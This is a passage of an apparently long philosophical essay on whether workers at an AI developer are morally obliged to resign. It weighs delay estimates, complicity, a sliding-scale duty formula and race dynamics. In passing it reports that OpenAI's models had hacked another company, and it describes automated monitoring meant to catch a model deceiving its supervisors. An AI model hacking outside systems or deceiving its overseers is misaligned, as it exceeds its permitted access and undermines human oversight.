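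Suppose Daniel's company resembles Anthropic, 500 equally able people do the research behind its pretraining, and losing six weeks of their work would delay dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days. If Daniel left and nobody replaced him for a year, the company would lose about a tenth of a week of the whole team's work (52 weeks divided by 500).

(52 ÷ 500) ÷ 6 × 60 hours ≈ 1 hour

To estimate how many lives an hour's delay would save, we need to know how much delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a year's delay would lower that risk from 10 percent to 9 percent. That would prevent 80 million expected deaths, or about 9,100 per hour of delay.

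| What happens after Daniel leaves | Delay | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces him for a year | 1 hour | 9,100 |
| An equally good researcher replaces him after three months | 15 minutes | 2,300 |
| He does the same work for a rival | None | None |

All these figures are far below 80,000, but the first two are still enormous by everyday standards. Parfit warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very high, as they are here.

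The calculation leaves out the people who would die during the delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is roughly 7,100 an hour. If superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of going well and would then prevent all of them, an hour's delay means about 6,400 more deaths. Daniel's leaving would still save 2,700 lives on balance. But if a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by only half a percentage point, leaving would prevent about 4,600 deaths and allow 6,400. So we can't tell from the marginal count whether his leaving would do good unless we know how well people would use the extra time. The count also leaves out future generations, and including them would give extinction more weight.

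A training delay also differs from a withdrawal of labour, because Anthropic's researchers kept working. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work, with more than a hundred others to follow. When pretraining begins in January, the company can use whatever its researchers discovered in the meantime. If Daniel resigns, the company loses the discoveries he would have made, and safety work gains his labour only if he takes a job in it.

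This suggests that an hour is an underestimate, as do other results from the same forecasting work. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Slowing the research a little with every new model delays superintelligence much more than starting one training run late.

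We can check the estimate in another way. Suppose dangerous capabilities are three years away, 10,000 researchers are working towards them, and progress is proportional to their number. Removing one researcher for the whole period would delay those capabilities by one ten-thousandth of three years, or 2.6 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because progress also depends on chips, and Daniel's colleagues could use his. A delay of one to three hours seems a reasonable estimate if nobody replaces him, and a much shorter one if somebody does.

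### Reasons that do not depend on the outcome

People who think that Daniel should leave even if it changes nothing need a reason that doesn't depend on the effects of his leaving. Kutz's reason is that Daniel intentionally takes part in what the company does. Budolfson objects that if participation or complicity alone made an act wrong, far too much would be wrong, including buying almost anything in a shop, since the goods were transported using fuel from oil companies that routinely do serious wrong.

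Budolfson proposes that the reason against an act is stronger when the harm is more essential to the act. He notes that Australians and New Zealanders eat meat much as Americans do, but their farmers generally treat animals better. Buying meat is therefore compatible with decent farming, and he blames the cruelty in the United States mainly on producers and government policies that give them bad incentives. He contrasts this with an election, in which the voters together are the main cause of who wins. When the harm is less essential to an act, a person's own interests can more easily outweigh the reason against it.

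This explains the differences between the five people quite well. Walter could cook the same lunch in a hospital, where it would not support anything that endangers humanity. Joyce's pension could grow just as well from other companies. But Constance's money went to a company whose whole purpose was to build powerful models, and building them is Daniel's job. A defender of Daniel could say that a careful company might train the same models safely, just as a decent farmer can raise chickens. The danger would then come from the managers' haste and be less essential to his work. This defence depends on someone already knowing how to make such models safe. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and if nobody has one, the danger is part of what Daniel is making.

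Lawford-Smith argues that if a group could bring about something morally important, each person has a duty to help the group form. Consumers together have changed how companies produce things, for example, but a single boycotter usually can't. She says the first step is to signal that you are willing to cooperate if others do. At the very least, nobody should give others reason to believe that no one is willing. This fills the gap that Parfit left. If Daniel stays because he thinks nobody else would leave, and his colleagues stay because they think the same about him, they can all be mistaken.

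Others will believe a signal only if the sender gives something up to send it. Lawford-Smith worries that some signals require too little sacrifice, and she recommends ethical shopping partly because it is a moderate and regular expense. By this standard, the employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI sent a weak signal, and Coxon sent a much stronger one by giving up his unvested shares. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Coxon's departure drove a surge of anxiety about AI's dangers, and that within days the heads of several companies were calling for slower development. We can't attribute all of this to his resignation, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had hacked another company. But the resignation probably did more than remove one researcher's work.

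Amodei gives a less dramatic example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, but companies competing for scarce researchers plausibly pay attention to why they lose them. If so, Daniel should tell his managers why he is leaving and the rival developer why he isn't joining it.

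Lawford-Smith thinks the effects of signals grow exponentially, as each person who responds influences others. That happens only if each signal persuades more than one person on average. If each resignation persuades an average of half a person to resign, Daniel's will lead to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or one more resignation in total. His signal then doubles his effect, which is worth having but won't start a mass movement.

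Daniel might do better with a conditional promise, in which he and his colleagues agree to resign if 200 of the company's 500 pretraining researchers sign up. The company could replace Daniel in a few months, but it could hardly replace 200 people at once. He would give up little by signing until the 200th person signed, so his colleagues might doubt that he meant it. A binding agreement would be more convincing. Walter and Joyce have much less influence to offer, because few people would ask why Walter had left one cooking job for another, and only Joyce's pension scheme would know that she had changed funds.

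If Ingrid stays, outsiders may also wrongly conclude that someone who knows the tests thinks the company is safe. She can correct this by saying publicly what she believes, as Hubinger and Marks did without resigning.

### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

AI developers make the same argument about themselves that George's colleague made about George. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In his November essay, he added that Anthropic's existence could make AI safer overall, because rivals would copy its safety research and responsible practices. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

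That admission matters because a rival who would build the same system "anyway" might build it much later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, published ideas and leaked secrets. By that estimate, the American developers bring their rivals' models forward by about seven months, so they can't treat their rivals' speed as independent of their own work.

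A simple game illustrates Bradley and Saad's objection that the race argument is self-fulfilling when everyone adopts it. Suppose a company believes it is more careful than its rival and makes these estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 2% | 9% |
| Company hurries | 5% | 7% |

If the rival hurries, the company lowers the risk by hurrying too, because otherwise the less careful of the two will be ahead. If the rival goes slowly, hurrying more than doubles the risk. With these numbers, the company should hurry only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the rival will. But the rival may think it is the careful one and make the same estimates with the roles reversed. Each then hurries because it expects the other to, and they end up with a 7 percent risk when both would have preferred 2 percent.

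Companies have put this reasoning into their rules. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This change gives competitors less reason to expect restraint from OpenAI.

Bradley and Saad think the leading company has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. The game suggests a reason, which is that rivals have less cause to fear falling behind if the leader slows down. If ChinaTalk is right, they also have less to copy. A company near the back would have neither effect by slowing down. The commentator thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that its effort to stay in front pushes others to race towards superintelligence,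 and that by Amodei's own account it could still set a good example from second place.

The Anthropic delay shows that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for a few weeks earlier in the autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic gave up six weeks in that race to postpone the danger by only two or three days. That is a good argument for companies to try to arrange a joint slowdown.

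The race argument can also fail because a company may be wrong to think it is the careful one. Every developer has a motive to believe this about itself, and an investor such as Constance has a motive to believe it about the company she invests in. If the company is no more careful than its rival, hurrying increases the risk whatever the rival does.

Daniel gains little by borrowing his employer's argument. If it succeeds, the company is not wrong to hurry, and he isn't complicit in any wrong by helping it. If it fails, he has to argue that he is replaceable himself, which is self-fulfilling in much the same way. He is easy to replace only because many other researchers are willing to do the work, and some of them are willing only because they believe they are easy to replace. But he can't change their minds by reasoning correctly on his own, so his excuse is better than the company's.

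### When AI does much of the work

Only another chemist could have taken George's place in the laboratory, but an AI developer may be able to replace a worker who leaves without hiring anybody. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Engineers increasingly direct and review its work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

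Suppose Daniel's company works the same way and he supervises a group of agents. If he leaves, his manager can assign the agents to a colleague that afternoon. If the colleague has time to direct them well, the company will lose very little, and the delay we estimated at an hour might shrink to a few minutes.

But his colleagues may already be supervising as many agents as they can. In that case the company would lose the agents' work along with his own until it replaced him. The average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code each day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the company could lose far more code when an engineer leaves than it would have then. However, code is a poor measure of progress. Infobae notes that the company's filing does not define a contribution, and a thousand routine changes may matter less than one good idea about training. Daniel's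 importance now depends mainly on whether he has ideas and judgment that neither the agents nor his colleagues have.

This also affects how complicit he is. Someone who chooses what thousands of agents will work on is more like Aquinas's architect than the carpenter, even if he no longer writes code. As AI takes over the routine work, the people who remain have more influence over what the company builds, and it is harder for them to say they were only following a plan.

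Ingrid may be becoming harder to replace, while ordinary programmers are becoming easier to replace. Mint describes an automated system at Anthropic that flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. If so few cases reach people, it matters a great deal who reviews them, because a less attentive replacement might miss the one that showed a model deceiving its supervisors.

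Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of Anthropic's research that the company measured. If AI reaches full autonomy in research, researchers will lose most of their power to slow development by refusing to take part. A promise by 200 people to resign together might worry Daniel's company in 2026 but have little effect a few years later, so researchers considering a joint refusal have a reason to organise it soon. Automation is also shifting Anthropic's dependence from labour to capital. In April 2026, the value of its own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly spending on staff (excluding payments in shares) for the first time.

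## How much effort is reasonable

If Daniel resigned, he would delay dangerous AI by a few hours at most. He would also give up $380,000 a year and shares worth $2 million on paper. DeGrazia thought complicity, harm and difficulty all affect what counts as a reasonable effort, but he didn't explain how to weigh them against one another. Until we can do that, his rule doesn't settle whether Daniel must resign.

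### A sliding scale

In *Responding to Global Poverty*, the philosophers Barry and Øverland distinguish the necessary cost of doing something from the required cost. The necessary cost is what a person would have to give up to do it. The required cost is the most she has a duty to give up. Suppose you have a duty to spend up to an hour helping a stranded driver. You must help if it would take 20 minutes, but not if it would take all day. If you help anyway, you do more than your duty.

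In the duty of non-support, the necessary cost is the difficulty of withdrawing, and the required cost rises with complicity and severity. The simplest way to write this is

D ≤ K × C × S

D is difficulty, or what the person would lose by withdrawing in the least burdensome way, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (her life). C is her complicity, from 0 to 1. S is the severity of the harm, taking account of its probability, also from 0 to 1. K is the greatest sacrifice the duty can require of anyone, on the same scale as D. If the inequality holds, she must withdraw. If it doesn't, she may continue, though she may still have to take some less burdensome step.

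We multiply complicity by severity because a person should owe nothing if either is zero. Choosing K is harder because it requires a moral judgment that no measurement can settle. The online essay *Veganism is Virtuous, but not Obligatory* illustrates how much depends on such judgments. It compares Anne, whose laptop holds the only pictures of her dead family, with John, who keeps an identical laptop switched on because he quite likes the light. Charging the laptops does equal harm to the environment, but John has a much stronger obligation to stop. The essay concludes that whether people must avoid an act depends on both how wrong it is and how much they would sacrifice by avoiding it, which is close to DeGrazia's view. But it argues that people may eat meat, because giving it up is a significant sacrifice for most of them and buying it does harm indirectly.

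How much a person must sacrifice to avoid a harm also depends on how they are connected to it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains Barry and Øverland's view with a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm. If she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. Barry and Øverland think Sue must sacrifice much more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

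Daniel is probably closest to enabling harm, because the danger depends on what his managers and the models do next. But enabling can be serious. Barry and Øverland are especially disturbed by trade that gives governments and private actors the means to do harm, and a powerful model could be such a means. Woollard also thinks that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm. If a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives away Victor's own car, which would have stopped it, she thinks Bob harms him. An engineer who switched off a safeguard that the law guaranteed to the public might do harm in the same way.

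Barry and Øverland also think that people who know they make no difference to a harm owe less than those who do, but significantly more than people who have no part in it. If they are right, Daniel's replaceability lowers his score for complicity, but not to zero.

### Four other standards

Nobis asks people to avoid supporting very bad practices when they can easily do so. He didn't say that they may support such practices whenever avoiding them is hard, and a standard that allowed this would be too lenient. The guards at a concentration camp might have found it hard to leave, but the worse the camp was, the more trouble they should have taken to get out.

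Like the sliding scale, the Catholic rule on material cooperation requires better reasons for graver wrongs and closer help. However, the reason doesn't have to be something the helper would lose by refusing. Ingrid, the safety researcher, can appeal to the catastrophe she hopes to prevent, whereas the inequality includes only what she would lose by leaving. Someone who uses the sliding scale has to weigh the good Ingrid does separately, as a consideration that might outweigh her duty.

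Some people think we must refuse to take part in a sufficiently grave wrong, whatever the consequences. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), some deontologists treat prohibitions on harming people as absolute, while others would override them to avoid a catastrophe. Catholic theologians also absolutely forbid formal cooperation, in which the helper intends the wrong. Farrell notes that the helpers in Alphonsus Liguori's examples act from fear of death or severe punishment, and their cooperation is still wrong.

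Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's own losses can ever justify killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* says many think they cannot. Others would give them some weight. For example, if killing an innocent person were permissible only to save at least 100 strangers, it might be permissible to save 90 people when you are one of them. But even if personal losses can never justify killing, it doesn't follow that a worker must accept any loss rather than help a company that might kill people.

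Finally, standard consequentialists think we should make any sacrifice that prevents a greater harm. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people should give to famine relief until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. On this view, complicity doesn't matter in itself. If a schoolteacher could prevent as much harm as Daniel by giving up as much, she would have the same duty to do it.

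### What makes it difficult to leave

Mateus, 26, is a junior engineer on Daniel's team who also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill nearly everyone. He earns $190,000 a year and sends $2,000 a month to his parents in Brazil. If he resigned, he would have sixty days to find another employer to sponsor his visa or leave the United States. The rival developer would sponsor him, but the hospital software firm and five other companies have said no. In Brazil he could earn about $45,000. His partner is training as a nurse in San Francisco and can't move for two years.

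Lost income is the easiest part of difficulty to measure, but the number of dollars lost is a poor guide to how hard a move would be. Walter, the canteen cook, would lose $10,000 a year by moving to a restaurant, and this might hurt him more than losing $380,000 would hurt Daniel, who would still earn $220,000.

Losing income is more serious for people with dependants. Mateus's parents would have to manage on less money, and Walter's wife might lose her dialysis. People usually have stronger duties to their families than to strangers, so Walter isn't just putting his own interests first when he stays for his wife's sake.

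Workers whose visas are tied to an employer may have to leave the country if they quit and can't find a new sponsor in time. Mateus would have to take whatever job he could find in sixty days, whereas Daniel could live on his savings for a year while he looked for work he liked. Mateus may also be limited to employers that raise the same concerns, since the companies most willing to sponsor an AI engineer may be other AI developers.

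Specialised skills have a similar effect. Daniel knows how to train enormous models, which is worth far more to a developer than to a hospital. If he left, he would lose satisfying work as well as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers count a loss of freedom as a sacrifice even if the person would be equally well off. On their view, giving up a chosen career is a sacrifice even if the new one is pleasant and well paid.

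It also takes effort to find out what one is supporting and how to stop. Joyce would have to look into every company in her pension fund. Daniel and Mateus already know what they are helping to build, but Mateus may need weeks of research and a lawyer to learn which employers could sponsor him.

How much all this matters depends on the alternatives. Daniel's easiest way to leave is to join the rival developer, but he would be just as complicit there, so it doesn't count as withdrawing. Moving to the hospital software firm would count. Alternatives also change over time, so a duty to make a reasonable effort includes a duty to look for an easier way out. Walter can't move to the hospital kitchen before spring, but he can ask to hear about vacancies, and he may have to leave when one comes up.

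### High pay and self-inflicted costs

Daniel would certainly feel the loss of $600,000 a year, but we shouldn't count all of it as a sacrifice. If we did, a company could weaken its employees' duty to leave by paying them more, and the most dangerous company in the industry could excuse its whole staff by doubling their salaries. A contract killer can't justify continuing to kill on the grounds that no honest job pays as well.

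A plausible solution is to count losses in full when they threaten someone's health, home or family, and to count the loss of luxuries much less. Ignoring all pay above what the person could earn in a decent job goes too far. By that standard Daniel would lose nothing by taking the hospital software firm's offer, even though he would have to move to a smaller home and might have to retire later.

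*Veganism is Virtuous, but not Obligatory* would object that there is no real difference between needs and wants. Its example is a daily supplement that adds one hour to your life if you take it for sixty years. Nobody would call this a need, even though you would die earlier without it. But even if needs are only things we want very much, some wants matter more than others, and Walter's wife wants dialysis more than anyone wants a second house. Woollard argues in *Dimensions of Demandingness* that when we call a moral principle too demanding, we already distinguish between kinds of cost, in several ways.

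Some costs of leaving also result from a person's own choices. Suppose Daniel bought a house last year with a mortgage he could afford only on his present salary. If he resigned, he would have to sell it at a loss.

Barry and Wiens discuss a similar problem in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. She should return it, but if she has built her life around it and returning it would leave her worse off than if she had never received it, John's claim on her may be weaker. She can't use this defence if she suspected something was wrong with the gift.

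The same distinction makes sense for employees. If Daniel had bought the house before he began to worry about AI, he would be like the innocent Susan. If he already thought his work might help to kill everyone, he took on the mortgage knowing that he might have to leave, so the mortgage should count for less. Otherwise people could escape the duty by borrowing as much as possible. It should still count for something, because he would suffer the loss, and so would any children he had, who didn't choose it.

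Unvested shares raise the same issue. Companies delay giving shares to employees partly to make leaving expensive, and Daniel accepted those terms. Mateus also chose a job that his visa depends on. If he learned about the danger only after he arrived, that choice shouldn't count against him. Even if he already knew, he couldn't have foreseen that six other employers would refuse to sponsor him.

### Two workers under every standard

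To apply the standards to Daniel and Mateus, suppose again that their company acts wrongly and that the severity of the wrong is 0.9. Daniel gets 0.7 for complicity, which is about the average of his earlier scores for contribution, knowledge and shared purpose. Mateus gets 0.4, because he is junior and has no say in what the company trains. Suppose also that K is 50, which means nobody has to make a sacrifice more than half as bad as losing their life.

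Daniel's difficulty is 15, made up of 8 for the lower salary and less interesting work and 7 for the unvested shares. Mateus's is 35, because he would be separated from his partner, earn much less and have little to send his parents. These scores are invented too.

Daniel: 50 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 31.5, which is more than 15

Mateus: 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18, which is less than 35

So Daniel must resign, but Mateus doesn't have to. If we halved Daniel's complicity because the company could replace him, the sacrifice required of him would be 15.75 points, and he would still have to resign, though only just. Once his shares had vested, he would lose only 8 points by leaving, and the answer would be much clearer.

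Only a very different K would change these results. Daniel must resign if K is at least 24, and Mateus must resign only if it is at least 98. People who disagree greatly about how much morality can require could therefore agree about both men if they accept the other scores.

However, Mateus isn't free to carry on as before. Suppose he could move to the team that runs the company's payroll software. The company would keep sponsoring his visa, but he would lose 4 points from slower promotion. His complicity would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. To find out how much he must give up for this reduction, we can replace C with 0.3.

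50 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 13.5

This is more than 4, so he should ask for the transfer. He should also keep looking for a sponsor outside the industry.

The table compares the sliding scale with the other standards.

| Standard | Daniel | Mateus |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale, with K at 50 | Must resign | May stay, but must change teams |
| Avoid only what is easy to avoid | Probably may stay | May stay |
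| Catholic doctrine, if they cooperate materially | Must resign | Probably may stay for now |
| Catholic doctrine, if they cooperate formally | Must resign | Must resign |
| Refuse whatever the cost | Must resign | Must resign |
| Accept any cost smaller than the harm prevented | Depends on the value of delay | Depends on the value of delay |

The sliding scale and the rule on material cooperation are the only standards that clearly distinguish between the two men. Daniel stays for money and interesting work, which are weak reasons for helping so closely with so grave a wrong, while Mateus stays to keep his family together. But if training the models is wrong in itself, both men cooperate formally, and Mateus has to resign even if he is deported as a result.

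Daniel and Mateus also have the same obligations under the consequentialist standard, though for a different reason. On the more favourable earlier estimate of what delay achieves, Daniel's resignation would save about 700 lives on balance if the company replaced him after three months. Mateus's would save about 100 if it replaced him after two weeks with someone equally good. In either case the lives saved would far outweigh what the man would lose, so both would have to resign. On the less favourable estimate, delay causes more deaths than it prevents, so neither man should resign just to cause delay.

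This is a serious weakness in practice, because nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk. It also seems wrong that Mateus's circumstances make no difference. The sliding scale requires some guesswork too, but its conclusions don't depend on whether a few minutes' delay would save lives.

### Does an enormous harm swallow every cost?

If the loss people must accept rises with the severity of the harm, and the harm is human extinction, it might seem that they must accept any loss. Suppose a person had to give up her life rather than be responsible for 1,000 expected deaths. By Daniel's estimate, the expected death toll from AI is 800 million. If Joyce's pension fund made her responsible for one part in 800,000 of that toll, or 1,000 expected deaths, she would have to die rather than keep the fund.

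The sliding scale avoids this conclusion because S can't be greater than 1 and K sets a ceiling. But a critic could say the ceiling is arbitrary and that we included it only because we dislike that conclusion. So we need a reason to think there is a limit. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly in debates about how much people must do to help strangers.

Samuel Scheffler suggested that people may give their own interests extra weight, perhaps up to ten times as much as other people's. This works well when the stakes are ordinary, but if Mateus's resignation would save 100 lives and the loss to him is about a third of a life, he would have to count his own interests almost 300 times as heavily as other people's to justify staying. He could not justify it even under a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the extra weight grows with the size of the sacrifice,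 so that you might refuse to give up your life or your legs unless the benefit to others was twenty or thirty times as great.

An absolute limit would be enough. The encyclopedia mentions the view that nobody has to let herself be tortured to death, however many lives that would save. K is a much lower limit of the same kind. In *Asking Too Much* (2003), Cullity defends having some limit by arguing that certain fundamentally important goods are available only to people whose lives are not entirely devoted to helping others. Friendship may be one of them, since it would be hard to stay friends with someone who would abandon you whenever a stranger needed her more. If these goods are worth protecting in the lives we save, it would be strange if morality required us to give them all up in our own.

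Liam Murphy proposed that people need to do only as much as they would have to if everyone else did their share. If every researcher did their share, Daniel would still have to stop training models, so he can't justify staying by pointing out that his colleagues are staying. But he wouldn't have to make up for their inaction by, say, spending his savings on a campaign to close the company.

A limit on how much a person must sacrifice over a lifetime may be more useful, because AI isn't the only harmful industry, and Joyce could spend her whole pension avoiding investments in all of them. But if the limit were fixed, someone who had reached it wouldn't have to spend even one more dollar to save a drowning child. The encyclopedia describes a better version, in which each new sacrifice is a duty only if it achieves more than the last. Joyce would still have to avoid a terrible harm if she could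 do so for little money, but she wouldn't have to spend a lot to avoid a minor one.

The duty of non-support is also less open-ended than a duty to help. However much you give to famine relief, there is always someone else to save. But once Daniel has left the company and sold any shares he owns, he has stopped supporting it, and the duty requires nothing more of him as far as that company is concerned. Leaving and selling might still hurt him a lot, however.

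Limits on sacrifice depend only on how much the person with the duty would lose. A pupil at Joyce's school might point out that she could lose far more from Daniel's work than he would lose by resigning. She would be right, and the sliding scale counts her loss toward the severity of the harm. The limit means only that her loss can't justify demanding everything from everyone connected to it.

Some philosophers would reject any ceiling. They think that if morality is very demanding, the fault is ours for not living up to it. *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* adds that even common-sense morality might be extremely demanding in other possible circumstances. The ordinary duty not to kill already requires you to die if you could survive only by murdering someone. If a well-paid office job can contribute to human extinction, common-sense morality may now require much more than usual.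 This is a good argument against setting K very low, but it doesn't show that Walter must give up his wife's dialysis, because he contributes so little to the danger.

The objection that morality asks too much is therefore a better defense for Walter, Mateus and Joyce than for Daniel. After resigning, Daniel would still earn more than most people ever will, so no plausible limit on sacrifice would rule out asking him to resign.

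If Daniel waits three years for his shares to vest, leaving will cost him less, but he will have spent those years making the models more powerful. Barry and Øverland think that a stringent duty also requires a lot from people who fail to fulfil it, just as someone who breaks a stranger's leg must do much more to put things right than someone who is rude. If Daniel should have resigned at the beginning, he can't treat the $2 million as a reward for waiting, and he may have a duty to give much of it to efforts to reduce the danger.

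## Working for an AI developer

According to the method used for Daniel, Ingrid should resign too. Her earlier scores for contribution, knowledge and shared purpose average about 0.4, so the duty can require a sacrifice of at most 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 points. Moving to the government institute would cut her pay by two-thirds but let her continue similar work, which might be a sacrifice of 12 points. However, this calculation leaves out the good she hopes to do. She thinks her tests make a catastrophe less likely. Many people at AI developers give a similar reason for staying, including some who fear that the industry will end in disaster.

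### The case for joining

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, warns against most jobs at AI developers in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It recommends a few jobs in safety research, information security, some governance research, and designing rules for releasing models safely. People in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than they could elsewhere, and they may reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

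According to the guide, most other employees mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous systems closer. It advises readers to avoid jobs in sales, recruitment, communications, operations and similar areas unless they highly trust the company's leaders. Among technical jobs, training larger models probably speeds up progress the most, and building products on finished models speeds it up less. So Ingrid's job is among those recommended, while Daniel's is close to the worst. Walter's job counts as operations, though his cooking does little to bring superintelligence closer.

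80,000 Hours gives little weight to the excuse that somebody else would do the work. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you would do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you could do more harm than they would. The nonprofit last revised its guide substantially in August 2024, and it discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Readers might discount the advice a little because of that connection, although the guide steers them away from most jobs at Anthropic.

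The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause this. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence currently justify building it. In his view, a company can defend trying to build it only by arguing that someone else would do so anyway.

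He went because he thinks helping to design Claude's character may be the most useful thing he can do, and because he expects to learn a lot from seeing up close how a leading company develops AI. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can set an example for others, share evidence of danger and support regulation, although he is less sure of this than he would like. He also says that even if Anthropic does more harm than good, he could still be right to work there, provided that his own work does good. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at organisations that are much more likely than Anthropic to do harm overall.

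The second reply matters more here because it would let a safety researcher stay at a company that she agreed was doing wrong. It is convincing when the good work is separate from the harm. A prison doctor may set prisoners' broken bones even if the prison is unjust. But if she revives prisoners so that interrogators can keep torturing them, she is helping with the torture, and the good she does for each patient doesn't settle whether she should be there. Ingrid has to work out whether her own work is separate from the harm or helps it continue.

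A capabilities researcher at Anthropic made a bolder case in an online discussion. The researcher thinks this work lowers the risk of extinction on balance, but sees about a 25 percent chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. Suppose the work lowers the risk by g if the researcher is right and raises it by h if not. Then it lowers the risk on average only if

0.75 × g > 0.25 × h

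The bet is favourable only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case, so if the harm would be immense, the benefit must be very large too. Even a favourable bet exposes eight billion people to a risk they had no say in, while the researcher earns a salary for making the bet.

A critic in the same discussion accused the researcher of special pleading, saying that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The researcher replied that we shouldn't judge people's character by harms they don't expect, but accepted that not taking the arguments seriously can be a grave moral failing. This reply helps Martin, who thinks the risk is tiny, much more than it helps Daniel.

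### Pay, status and respectability

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks nobody should work for an AI developer. She argues that money, power and prestige gradually change people's judgment without their noticing. One reader added that almost everyone expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everyone. It might be true of Ingrid, but her confidence isn't evidence that it is, since the others feel confident too.

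Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, says he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and changed his mind only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Love of the work was enough to mislead him. Daniel also loves the work, and the $2 million in shares he is due to receive could give him another reason to play down warnings.

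Outsiders have incentives too. A campaigner who stopped worrying about AI might lose her job and some of her friends. Carlsmith also refuses to promise that his new colleagues will never change his mind, since they might be right. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. Ingrid could do the same. She could also write down now what would make her resign and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere. Otherwise, she may explain those things away when they happen.

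Another objection is that safety work speeds up AI development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers. This technique made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Suppose Ingrid's tests bring dangerous AI forward by an hour. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, this raises the risk by

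0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1 in 900,000

If her tests lower the risk by more than that, they do more good than harm, so the loss of an hour is not a strong reason to stop.

Ingrid's work could do more harm by making the developer look respectable. Suppose results like hers reassure legislators, who then drop a bill that would have slowed AI development by a year. That would add the full percentage point of risk. Even a 1 percent chance that her work has this effect would be almost 90 times as bad as the lost hour.

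Carlsmith published his reservations partly so that people wouldn't read too much approval into his choice to work at Anthropic. Under his agreement with the company, he needs permission only to write about his work there, and he says he will have a strong reason to leave if he can't write as much as he wants. He admits that his choice still sends a signal, because he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

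In October 2026, Bengio published an open letter urging people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI developers. He said he was not judging those who stay, and he acknowledged that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. So he is also recruiting, though an alternative employer does answer people who say they have nowhere else to go.

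Bengio's appeal may persuade the wrong people to leave. If most of a company's safety researchers left and its capabilities researchers stayed, it would train models just as fast and check them less well. Bengio could reply that the safety researchers would do better work elsewhere, but they could not inspect a developer's unreleased models unless the developer let them. His letter is much more persuasive for Daniel than for Ingrid, because Daniel would stop making the company's models more powerful wherever he went next.

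### Dirty hands

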